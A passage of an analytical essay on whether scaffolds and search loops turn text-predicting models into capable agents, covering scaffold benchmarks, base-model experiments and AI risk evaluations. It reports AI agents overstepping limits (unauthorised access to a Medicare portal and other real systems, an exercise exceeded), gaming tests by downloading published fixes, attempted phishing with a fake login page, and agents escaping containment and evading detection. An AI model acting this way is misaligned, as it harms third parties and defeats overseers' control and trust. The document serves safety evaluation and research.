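Search also makes unusual outputs much more common. The best of 999 independent samples will, on average, score higher than 99.9% of what the model would produce. With feedback, the search can find even higher-scoring outputs, because each round starts from the best outputs of the last. Armstrong's concern that a search for high-scoring plans might return a dangerous one therefore applies to a model with no preferences once someone puts it in a search loop.

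Unlike a task string, a score doesn't drift, because the evaluator applies the same code to every candidate. But a score is just as easy to replace as a task string. If a delivery company uses a search to find routes with the shortest delays, changing a minus sign would make the same search look for routes with the longest.

The disadvantage is that a score measures only what its author included. If the delivery company forgot to count drivers' working hours, the search could choose routes that leave no time for breaks. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might propose reasonable routes by default, since most routes that people describe are reasonable. Selection weakens that default whenever an unreasonable route scores better.

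When a scaffold picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, the winner's score will tend to overstate its quality, even if scores are right on average. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error have the same normal distribution. On average, the winner will still be better than a typical candidate, but half of its apparent advantage will be error. If large errors are much more common than large differences in quality, nearly all of the advantage can be error.

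Writing a good score takes skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) examines how experts work with AlphaEvolve. They had to express their goals through inputs such as a problem description and a starting program, and many of the necessary details became clear only after they saw early results. They spent many months finding constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions. So although the loop is only a few lines of code, specifying the goal well can take much longer. The same would be true for someone with a harmful goal, unless a simple test of success already exists.

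### Work that is hard to score

Search works best when evaluation is fast, cheap and accurate, and when failed attempts do no lasting damage. Matrix multiplication meets all these conditions, but 1,000 candidates at five hours each would still take 5,000 hours of processor time. Many processors can share that work. A laboratory that could run only one week-long attempt at a time would need almost ten years for 500 attempts.

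Besides scoring each attempt, a search may need to undo it before trying another. A coding agent can restore the old version of a billing program and try again, but a company can't undo investors' reactions to a merger announcement and test a different one. A simulator can sometimes provide both the score and the reset, but its errors then become errors in the scores, and the search may find a plan that works only in the simulator.

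Search with an evaluator helps more with some harmful projects than with others. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can often install a copy, attack it thousands of times in private and see at once whether it crashes. Attempts to take control of an institution are harder to repeat, because the people involved remember earlier ones. Search could still help with parts of a takeover, such as the software, but it wouldn't supply the judgement needed to connect them.

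How easy outputs are to evaluate also affects how models improve in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that computers can easily check answers in these subjects, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that other abilities may not have accelerated in the same way.

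A model might overcome this limit by serving as the evaluator or by writing one. METR tested abilities close to both in its November 2026 update on AI capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, which went beyond tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

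In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September (METR, 2026). Such tasks test fairly directly whether a model could guide a search where no program can check the answer. If the model often prefers a bad argument to a good one, sampling more arguments will give it more chances to make that mistake.

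The limit shown by these results is shifting. METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because someone has to judge each answer, which also makes search difficult on those tasks. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection.

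For now, people have to supply much of the judgement when success is hard to define. Improving a non-agentic model's judgement will reduce that need, even if the model never acquires a goal of its own, because a model that can reliably tell a good plan from a bad one can score plans for anyone who asks.

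## How much of an agent's ability comes from training and how much from the scaffold

Claude Code, Codex and the other successful agents of 2025 and 2026 run on models that developers had already trained to act by setting them tasks, letting them use tools and rewarding them for finishing. When such a model does well in a simple scaffold, the scaffold is evidently enough for a model with that training. But the scaffolding argument is about models that only predict text, which might do much worse in the same scaffold.

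An agent's ability can't be divided into a percentage from the model and a percentage from the scaffold, because the agent needs both to act. To edit a file, for example, the model must write the commands and the scaffold must run them. Researchers can only measure the effect of changing one part while keeping the other fixed, and they have done so by running one model in several scaffolds and several models in one scaffold. The most relevant test would compare a base model with its task-trained version in the same scaffold, but few studies have done this.

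### How developers train agents

Reinforcement learning for agents needs tasks that a program can score. The model attempts a task inside a scaffold, the program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a fairly small example, with 2,699 coding tasks and up to 200,000 tokens of context.

A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

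Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts fix a bug and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

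If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The method therefore works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes. It also gives every step of an attempt the same credit, even though a failed 100-step attempt may contain 99 good steps. Chen and colleagues call this a central problem in training for long tasks. Scoring each step separately gives better information, but one study that did this for mathematics needed 800,000 human labels.

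Rewarding results may also give a model a preference about the effects of its outputs, in which case it is no longer non-agentic.

### One model in several scaffolds

A comparison of scaffolds has to allow for luck, because an agent gets different results each time it repeats the same tasks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people checked for clarity and fair tests.

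The three scaffolds were very different. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of opening text, and does no compaction. Claude Code gives the model special tools for reading and editing files and 16,600 tokens of opening text, and does compaction automatically. The third, OpenCode, is an open-source product that resembles Claude Code.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold switched the result between pass and failure on a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating a run in the same scaffold also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line or reverted it to a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus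 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hardest tasks.

Some combinations of model and scaffold did behave differently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't compact its context, but this did less harm than one might expect. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 runs on the hardest tasks overflowed the context window, but the model also failed most of those tasks in the scaffolds that compact.

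METR measures time horizons mostly in plain scaffolds, so some critics think it has missed much of the recent progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which some model calls propose actions and others rate them.

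When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code had a longer horizon than the plain scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did in 14.5%, so neither product was detectably better. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its horizon. The test may still be slightly unfair to both products, which are mostly used by people who check on the work as it proceeds. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

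*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for long AI research tasks. Three leading models ranked in the same order in three scaffold settings. The scaffold affected the consistency of a model's runs more than it affected the model's best run.

Other studies found much larger differences. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs with nine models, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) highlights the gaps those runs showed between SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software work, and a general-purpose scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The rows below use different tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

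| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 12% (general-purpose) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (general-purpose) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex) | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | 4.2 |
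| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

A scaffold poorly suited to the task can evidently waste most of a good model's ability. Sometimes the problem is just a poor connection between the scaffold and the test. Liu and Han cite a result from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Among scaffolds that work properly, the differences are usually smaller, and they seem to shrink as models improve. The two small versions of GPT-5.4 gained 12 to 15 points from Codex, while the full model gained 4.

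There are exceptions to this too. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, one scaffold had the best average with each of the three models tested. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in one scaffold and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. But building a capable agent doesn't require the ideal scaffold. Several are good enough, and at least one of those is about 100 lines long.

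### Several models in one scaffold

That scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, which is little more than the loop from the weather example with a command line as its only tool. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in it to compare the models themselves. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, solved 76.8%. By autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% of the tasks in Liu and Han's larger set that it completed in all three scaffolds, and 37 of the 45 hardest.

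The scaffold changed slightly over this time. Early versions searched the model's text for commands, while later ones use the models' built-in format for tool calls, and the maintainers warn that the two sets of scores may not be comparable. Some of the gain may also come from memory, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recall the contents of the public projects in SWE-bench. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rise of this size.

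Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the models. But newer models differ from older ones in size, training text and reinforcement learning, so these scores don't show which difference was responsible. A skeptic of the scaffolding argument could attribute the whole rise to training on tasks, while a supporter could attribute it to better prediction.

Whether models or scaffolds seem to matter more also depends on which ones a study includes. Liu and Han cite the test Agents' Last Exam, in which the scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points and the scores of one model in five scaffolds spanned 4.9. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reaches the opposite conclusion, that scaffolds matter more, from a leaderboard on which six leading models in a shared scaffold spanned only 4.9 points. Those six were similar in ability, and including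 models from two years earlier would have made the range much wider.

### Whether scaffolds increasingly decide success

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the scaffold and less on the model. They base this partly on what researchers choose to study. Of the 584 papers they classify under execution, 338 concern coordination among agents, 245 concern recovery from errors and only one concerns the basic loop.

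Chen and colleagues admit that the larger number of papers about scaffolds is weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models. Researchers can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon, whereas training a new model is expensive, so they would write more papers about scaffolds even if models mattered more. Chen and colleagues also note that elaborate ways of dividing up a task can make results worse, and that the 1,547 papers they examined don't include the controlled comparison that would settle the question.

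The controlled comparisons described above mostly count against the claim, at least for strong models on software tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found that with the model fixed, the score did not rise significantly while token use nearly doubled. This is hard to reconcile with scaffolds becoming more important.

High scores could hide some of the scaffold's effect. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 97% or 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take people less than an hour, so a better scaffold could raise that score only slightly. However, the larger gaps in the table above mostly involve older or smaller models, or scaffolds that weren't designed for the task.

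The claim is more plausible where a model lacks something specific that code can supply. Liu and Han cite a package for managing context that nearly doubled a small model's score when the context window held only 20,000 tokens. Dip and colleagues' checks on faulty databases helped every model they tested. The length of the task may also matter. The hardest tasks in Liu and Han's study take people a few hours, so the results are weak evidence about projects that last for weeks, where an agent depends much more on its notes and summaries.

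### A base model as an agent

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a pure predictor in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They put six base models into existing scaffolds without changing any weights. On SWE-bench Verified, with SWE-agent, the models solved 7.1% to 37.7% of tasks in a single attempt. They also solved 12.5% to 26.7% of a set of command-line tasks.

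Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers adapted the scaffold to text prediction. It presents the task as a log in which thoughts, commands and results alternate. The log opens with three steps from another agent's run that explore the project but don't reveal the fix, and the base model continues from there. The scaffold also gives one hint if the model tries to submit its work before changing anything, and another if it keeps repeating an action.

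On a sample of 100 tasks, the base version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 42% with the chosen log format and 14.7% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format. Without the three opening steps, it solved 28%. A trained model can do well in many scaffolds, but a base model needs one that makes the right continuation likely. Such a scaffold is still ordinary code and text, so adapting it requires no training.

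Two of the base models had trained versions for comparison. Qin and colleagues ran those in the original SWE-agent scaffold.

| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Actively tested its work | 86% | 97% | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
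| Explicitly submitted an answer | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended without changing the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The base models could search a project, edit files and run tests. They were much worse at responding to a failed test and at finishing. Those abilities matter most on long jobs, so the difference between base and trained models probably grows with the length of the job. If a project needs three fixes like these in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, the base version of MiMo would complete it about 5% of the time and the trained version about 41%.

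MiMo's base version was also inconsistent. In eight attempts at each of the 500 tasks, it solved 59.4% at least once but only 16.4% every time. A search with a reliable test suite could pick out the occasional successes, but the base model would still solve fewer tasks than the trained model does in a single attempt.

The comparison is not fully controlled because only the base models received the opening steps and hints. The trained score also depends on the setting. *LEGO-RL* started from what appears to be the same trained version of Qwen3.5-35B and measured it at 57% to 64% in three other scaffolds, compared with 49% in the table. The true gap between the base and trained Qwen models could therefore be wider than 15 points.

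The results still show that a model trained only to predict text can act on real software projects with a scaffold. The scaffold supplies much of the missing agency, but the model is substantially less competent than the trained version. Its success rate was about half that of the trained version for MiMo and about 70% for Qwen.

### What a base model has read

Modern base models have often been trained on records of agents at work, so "only predicts text" is a less simple description of them than it was in 2022. Qin and colleagues tested a model of their own at several points in its training. It solved 10.2% of the tasks just before the stage that added records resembling agent runs, and 27.3% by the end of that stage. The same stage also extended its context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the records may not account for the whole gain.

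The earlier stage had included questions, answers and instructions. By the end of that stage, the model almost always wrote commands in a valid form but rarely produced a working fix. After the stage with agent records, it edited and tested the code much more often.

None of this training rewarded the model for solving a task. The model learned to predict what an agent would write next, as it might learn to predict a novel or a legal brief. It can still be non-agentic by the definition used here, yet it is a far better agent once someone puts it in a loop. A developer who wants the safety of a pure predictor therefore has to consider the model's training data as well as its rewards.

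Direct training on examples has a similar effect, though it helps strong models less. Qin and colleagues trained four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples. The scores of the two weakest rose from about 7% to 19% or 20%. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%, well below that of the fully trained version.

Reinforcement learning may also change how an agent goes about a task. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials instead of working it out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Qin and colleagues checked 24,000 runs by base models for the same shortcut. The models tried to use the network in only 0.6% of runs, and seemed to be looking for the solution in 0.07%.

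We would expect this if rewarding a model for passing tests teaches it to find any way of passing them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the scaffolds differed and the base models began from three steps of honest local work. The base models may also have been too weak to think of the shortcut.

### When the scaffold is part of the training

Developers usually train a model inside a scaffold, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. *LEGO-RL* reports gains of 5.8, 6.4 and 9.4 points in three scaffolds after reinforcement learning on the same starting model. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less.

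A trained model can come to depend on habits that its scaffold encouraged, such as a particular way of editing files. Training has also taught models to do some of the work that scaffolds used to do, which is partly why scaffolds have become simpler. Early scaffolds prompted models to plan, check their work and keep going. A model that has learned these habits can run in mini-SWE-agent, whose code does none of this for it.

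The success of a 100-line agent in 2026 shows that little code is needed after years of expensive training for agency, but not that the same 100 lines would have been enough for a predictor. Qin and colleagues' experience with formats and opening steps suggests that a predictor needs more help.

### What people expected in 2023

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about this in the summer of 2023, before there was much evidence. Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, had written in favour of sharing information about what language model agents could do. He thought agents made of steps that people could understand, joined in ways that people could read, were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. If better scaffolds made agents more capable, developers could reach any given level of ability with weaker models, which would be less able to deceive anyone.

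Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, doubted that agents would develop through scaffolding. He expected developers to train models end to end, by rewarding them for results in complicated environments, and thought this would make a big difference to performance. He said Auto-GPT did not work, and that he knew of almost no task on which splitting a problem across separate model calls worked better than a good prompt.

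Another participant cited Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft decently with an elaborate scaffold and no further training. Habryka accepted the example but thought a company such as OpenAI would "just reinforcement learn a bunch" and add a little scaffolding that didn't matter much.

Christiano replied that models already did better when they wrote out their reasoning or used tools, and he offered to bet that these advantages would grow. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He thought the models' ability to reason in steps came almost entirely from copying human reasoning.

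Habryka was more accurate than Christiano about where the ability would come from. METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a good file-editing tool, which closely matches the product Habryka imagined. Triframe, with its separate advisers, actors and raters, is nearer to what Christiano had in mind. It worked well with GPT-5, but in METR's preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better with plain ReAct. Reinforcement learning has also produced more than marginal gains.

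Christiano was right about the part of the argument he offered to bet on. Written reasoning and tools now make an enormous difference, as the addition test by Sinha and colleagues showed for reasoning. Today's agents still work through readable commands, notes and plans, but developers have trained those steps for their results, the combination he hoped to avoid. He had expected agents to become about as useful as people before any serious gaming of rewards appeared, but METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and the fixes downloaded from GitHub suggest that the gaming came sooner.

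Seth Herd had made a bolder forecast that April in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. He thought that loops like Auto-GPT's would dramatically increase a model's effective intelligence, and that within a year the internet would be full of bots thinking things up and doing them. It took closer to three years for an agent like OpenClaw to become popular.

Herd later gave an explanation that applies to pure predictors. He had assumed that a model could reason in steps because people do, but people seldom write their steps down. They publish the proof or the finished program and leave out the false starts. Training text therefore contains many results but little of the thinking that produced them, so developers had to train reasoning separately, in models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

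If he is right, the weakness of predictors comes partly from a gap in their training data, and that gap is closing. Agents now produce vast numbers of transcripts in which they try something, fail and try again. Qin and colleagues' model improved sharply during the stage when its developers added text of this kind. Transcripts from better agents can therefore make later predictors better at acting, even if nobody rewards those predictors for results.

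## Whether the model's competence limits the danger

The simplest form of the competence reply is that a scaffold lets a model act but doesn't make it act well. An agent that plans badly, misses its own mistakes and repeats failed commands will do so whatever task it is given. On this view, an agent that can't keep a simulated vending machine stocked won't be able to run a criminal network either.

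Harmful projects may be harder than useful ones of the same length. A coding agent can ask its user for help, rerun the tests and restore yesterday's files. An agent trying to seize money or computers has to hide from most of the people who could help it, and its victims will change their passwords, call the police and warn others. The agent depends on the model's own ability to replan around these obstacles.

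Evaluators could also use this reply to measure danger safely. They can test an agent on tasks that are clearly easier than the harmful project and are either harmless or safe for people to supervise. An agent that fails at those tasks would fail at the project too.

Search with a good evaluator can find answers that a model almost never gives in a single call, so the reply needs one amendment. The competence that matters is the model's competence in the best scaffold someone is likely to build.

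### Four agents and twelve tasks

ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran such a test soon after the release of GPT-4. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) assessed how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with this ability can make money, use it to obtain computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

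The researchers built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude. The simplest had a command line and a place to write down its reasoning. The others could also browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of the model. The simplest agent's standing prompt gave it the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible.

The agents did not come close to achieving it. Of 48 runs, 9 succeeded and 3 partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read articles on the BBC's website. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and setting up a small language model on a rented server.

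The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed when something went wrong. In one run of more than a hundred actions, an agent tried to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a password. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing fake login page and got stuck trying to put it online. Another agent had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It tested its work with a command that would have shut down the scaffold permanently if the real program had been on that machine.

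Refusals don't explain these failures. The models had been trained to refuse unethical requests, and the agent with the fake login page refused ten times, but the researchers overrode the refusals because they were testing ability rather than willingness.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, since they had failed at considerably easier tasks. But they warned that their results set no upper bound on the danger from the underlying models. Someone could train them further, write better scaffolds or build tools that made the web easier for the models to use. The tests also did not give good assurance about the next generation of models, unless developers tested those models partway through training.

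They expected the limit to be much harder to measure once agents could replicate. Copies that earned their own money could spend it on more copies, further training and better scaffolds. An evaluator would then have to estimate what thousands of agents might do over several years.

### The same kind of judgement in 2026

By 2026, evaluators were asking what agents could do inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment.

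METR's main conclusion in a June 2026 progress report was that agents inside AI companies plausibly could start a minimal rogue deployment. METR also noted that agents can now recreate some complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust.

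The 2023 and 2026 assessments used different tests and considered different threats, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the judgement moved from "far from capable" in 2023 to "plausibly could start" a rogue deployment in 2026. Keeping a rogue deployment going while a company tries to shut it down requires much more planning and recovery than starting one. Limited competence therefore rules out less than it did in 2023, but it is still a reason to doubt the worst outcomes.

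The reply also supports a prominent safety judgement about current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

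That October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

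The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, much of these models' present safety depends on what they can't yet do, and each new model can remove some of that protection.

### A better model in the same scaffold

*The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 essay, describes how this protection could disappear quickly. It considers models that are already very good at tasks people finish quickly but poor at carrying out long plans, and calls the gap between those abilities the overhang. If a new scaffold or kind of training closed the gap, an AI could go from fairly harmless to very dangerous before anyone had adjusted.

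The essay notes that developers were writing scaffolds to work with any model. A scaffold can therefore run a model released later, often after a one-line change to its settings. Someone whose agent repeatedly fails at a harmful project can keep the goal, tools and notes, and wait for a better model.

The essay calls for a pause in training more powerful models, with careful experiments on agents built from weak ones. It opposes closing the gap early.

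METR's reviews show how quickly the limits of a model's competence can move. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence had not persuaded METR, which relied instead on later evidence that the model was incapable of such work in key fields. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any of those fields.

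By November, the assessment was less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, METR still considered the catastrophic risk low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Defenders of the competence reply can answer that developers should treat any limit as temporary. They can test each new model before release, set warning thresholds well below the dangerous level and add safeguards as models approach those thresholds. Progress has also been steadier than the essay suggested it might be. Time horizons have grown over a long series of models, not in one jump after someone found the right scaffold, so evaluators can roughly forecast when models will pass a limit.

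This is a good answer as long as testing keeps up with capabilities. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would have nearly doubled between 15 July and when the October review was published. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. And a test before release helps only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that fails it.

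### Harms that need only one success

The competence reply is most convincing when every stage of a project has to work, which isn't true of many crimes. Suppose an agent tries to defraud strangers, each attempt costs 5 cents in model calls, and one attempt in 500 brings in $200. Each success costs $25 on average, so the operation is profitable even though the agent fails 99.8% of the time. An evaluator who tried the agent on a few dozen targets would probably see it fail every time.

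Kinniment and colleagues warned of this sort of harm, writing that even "low-tech" threats such as blackmail could do significant damage if large numbers of agents carried them out.

The defender's answer is that failed attempts attract attention. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that a failed attempt gets the whole operation shut down. The chance of at least one success before the shutdown is then

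p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success and one failure in 100 leads to a shutdown, an operation has a 17% chance of succeeding at least once before a shutdown. If only one failure in 10,000 leads to a shutdown, the chance rises to 95%.

A model's limited competence is good protection against an attack on a closely guarded target, such as an AI company's own computers, where a single clumsy attempt may set off an alarm. It is little protection against fraud aimed at scattered strangers, because most of them will delete the message and report nothing. When a model fails consistently at a task, retrying that task is less useful, but an attacker with thousands of different targets needs only some of them to be easy.

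Rare behaviour also causes trouble for people who test agents. In a security exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

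If each run carried the same independent risk, a tester who stopped after two runs would have had a 63% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and ten runs would have had a 90% chance of including at least one incident. A few runs without an incident are therefore poor evidence about an agent that will run thousands of times. These runs weren't attempts at a catastrophe, so they don't give a success rate for one.

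### Harm from agents that judge badly

An agent can also do harm even when its task is harmless. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an agent search the internet for information about public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried several ways to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files.

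When this agent met an obstacle, it tried something else, which the agents of 2023 couldn't do, so it would be misleading to call it simply incompetent. But it lacked the judgement to see that some ways around the obstacle were unacceptable. An agent can be skilled at breaking into computers without recognising when it shouldn't. The competence reply leaves out this possibility by treating competence as one quantity, so that an agent too weak for a harmful project is also too weak to do much damage.

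Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a human configuration error had connected them to the internet. They had the skill to enter the systems but did not act on the possibility that the systems were real.

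A defender can reply that all this was minor compared with the catastrophes at issue. The Medicare portal held non-sensitive information about health services, and investigators had found no evidence by late September that the agent had accessed personal information. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other incident as severe as the four. An accident also has no plan behind it, so once the agent has its answer, it has no reason to hide, spread or return after someone locks it out.

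That distinction is fair, and the reply is still defensible as a claim about deliberate, long-running projects. But the damage from an accident depends on the agent's access as well as its skill. The same lapse of judgement could do far more damage if the agent controlled hospital equipment or a bank's payments. Limiting accidents therefore requires restricting the agent's access, even if the model is poor at planning.

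The Medicare case also weakens the hope that clumsy agents will give themselves away. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing its models' activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a general mailbox, and Australia's cyber security centre received a report five days later.

### Limits measured with a weak scaffold

A test measures the limits of a particular model in a particular scaffold, so a poor scaffold will make the model look safer than it is. Kinniment and colleagues suspected this of their own agents. More than half of one agent's failures ended in repetitive loops, and the researchers thought small changes to the scaffold or the model's training might affect such behaviour.

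Further training can raise the limit even when that isn't its purpose. OpenAI trained the released GPT-4 to be more helpful and harmless than the early version, and the released version completed a few more of the twelve tasks. The early version also had a smaller context window, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, training meant to make the model safer may also have made it better at the tasks that worried the researchers.

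*The Agency Overhang* also raises the possibility that a model could write better scaffolds for itself, without the huge computing power that training requires. The scaffold comparisons so far give only limited support to that fear, at least for strong models on software tasks.

This gives defenders a reasonable answer for today's strongest models. Evaluators can try several good scaffolds and leave a margin for better ones. They can also learn from how the public uses a model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and relied partly on the model's weeks of public use, during which no dramatic new capabilities had come to light. By then, many people had tried it in scaffolds that no evaluator would have thought of.

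Public use of a model gives useful evidence of its competence at ordinary work, but weaker evidence of its competence at harmful projects. Most users never attempt a harmful project, the released model has safeguards, and anyone who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet. This evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

The answer is weakest for base models, the kind at the centre of the scaffolding argument, because their performance depends heavily on how a scaffold presents the task. An evaluator who tried only the strict data format that Qin's group tested would have measured about a third of what one base model could do.

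A developer who relies on a predictor being a poor agent needs to test it in scaffolds designed for predictors. If other people can train the model further, the developer also needs to test a version with that training, because the original model's failures don't limit what they could build.

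## What a non-agentic model still assures, and against whom

Advocates of non-agentic AI want an assurance that will still hold when models plan better, since a model that plans badly may be harmless only until its successors improve. Even if they can build a model with no aims of its own, the value of this assurance depends on where a dangerous goal would come from.

### Where a goal can come from

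When developers reward a model for results during training, it can end up pursuing goals they didn't choose. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes incidents from the months before September 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. A non-agentic model can't pose this danger, by definition, because it has nothing to gain from a lie. But it is hard to show that a particular training method produces such a model.

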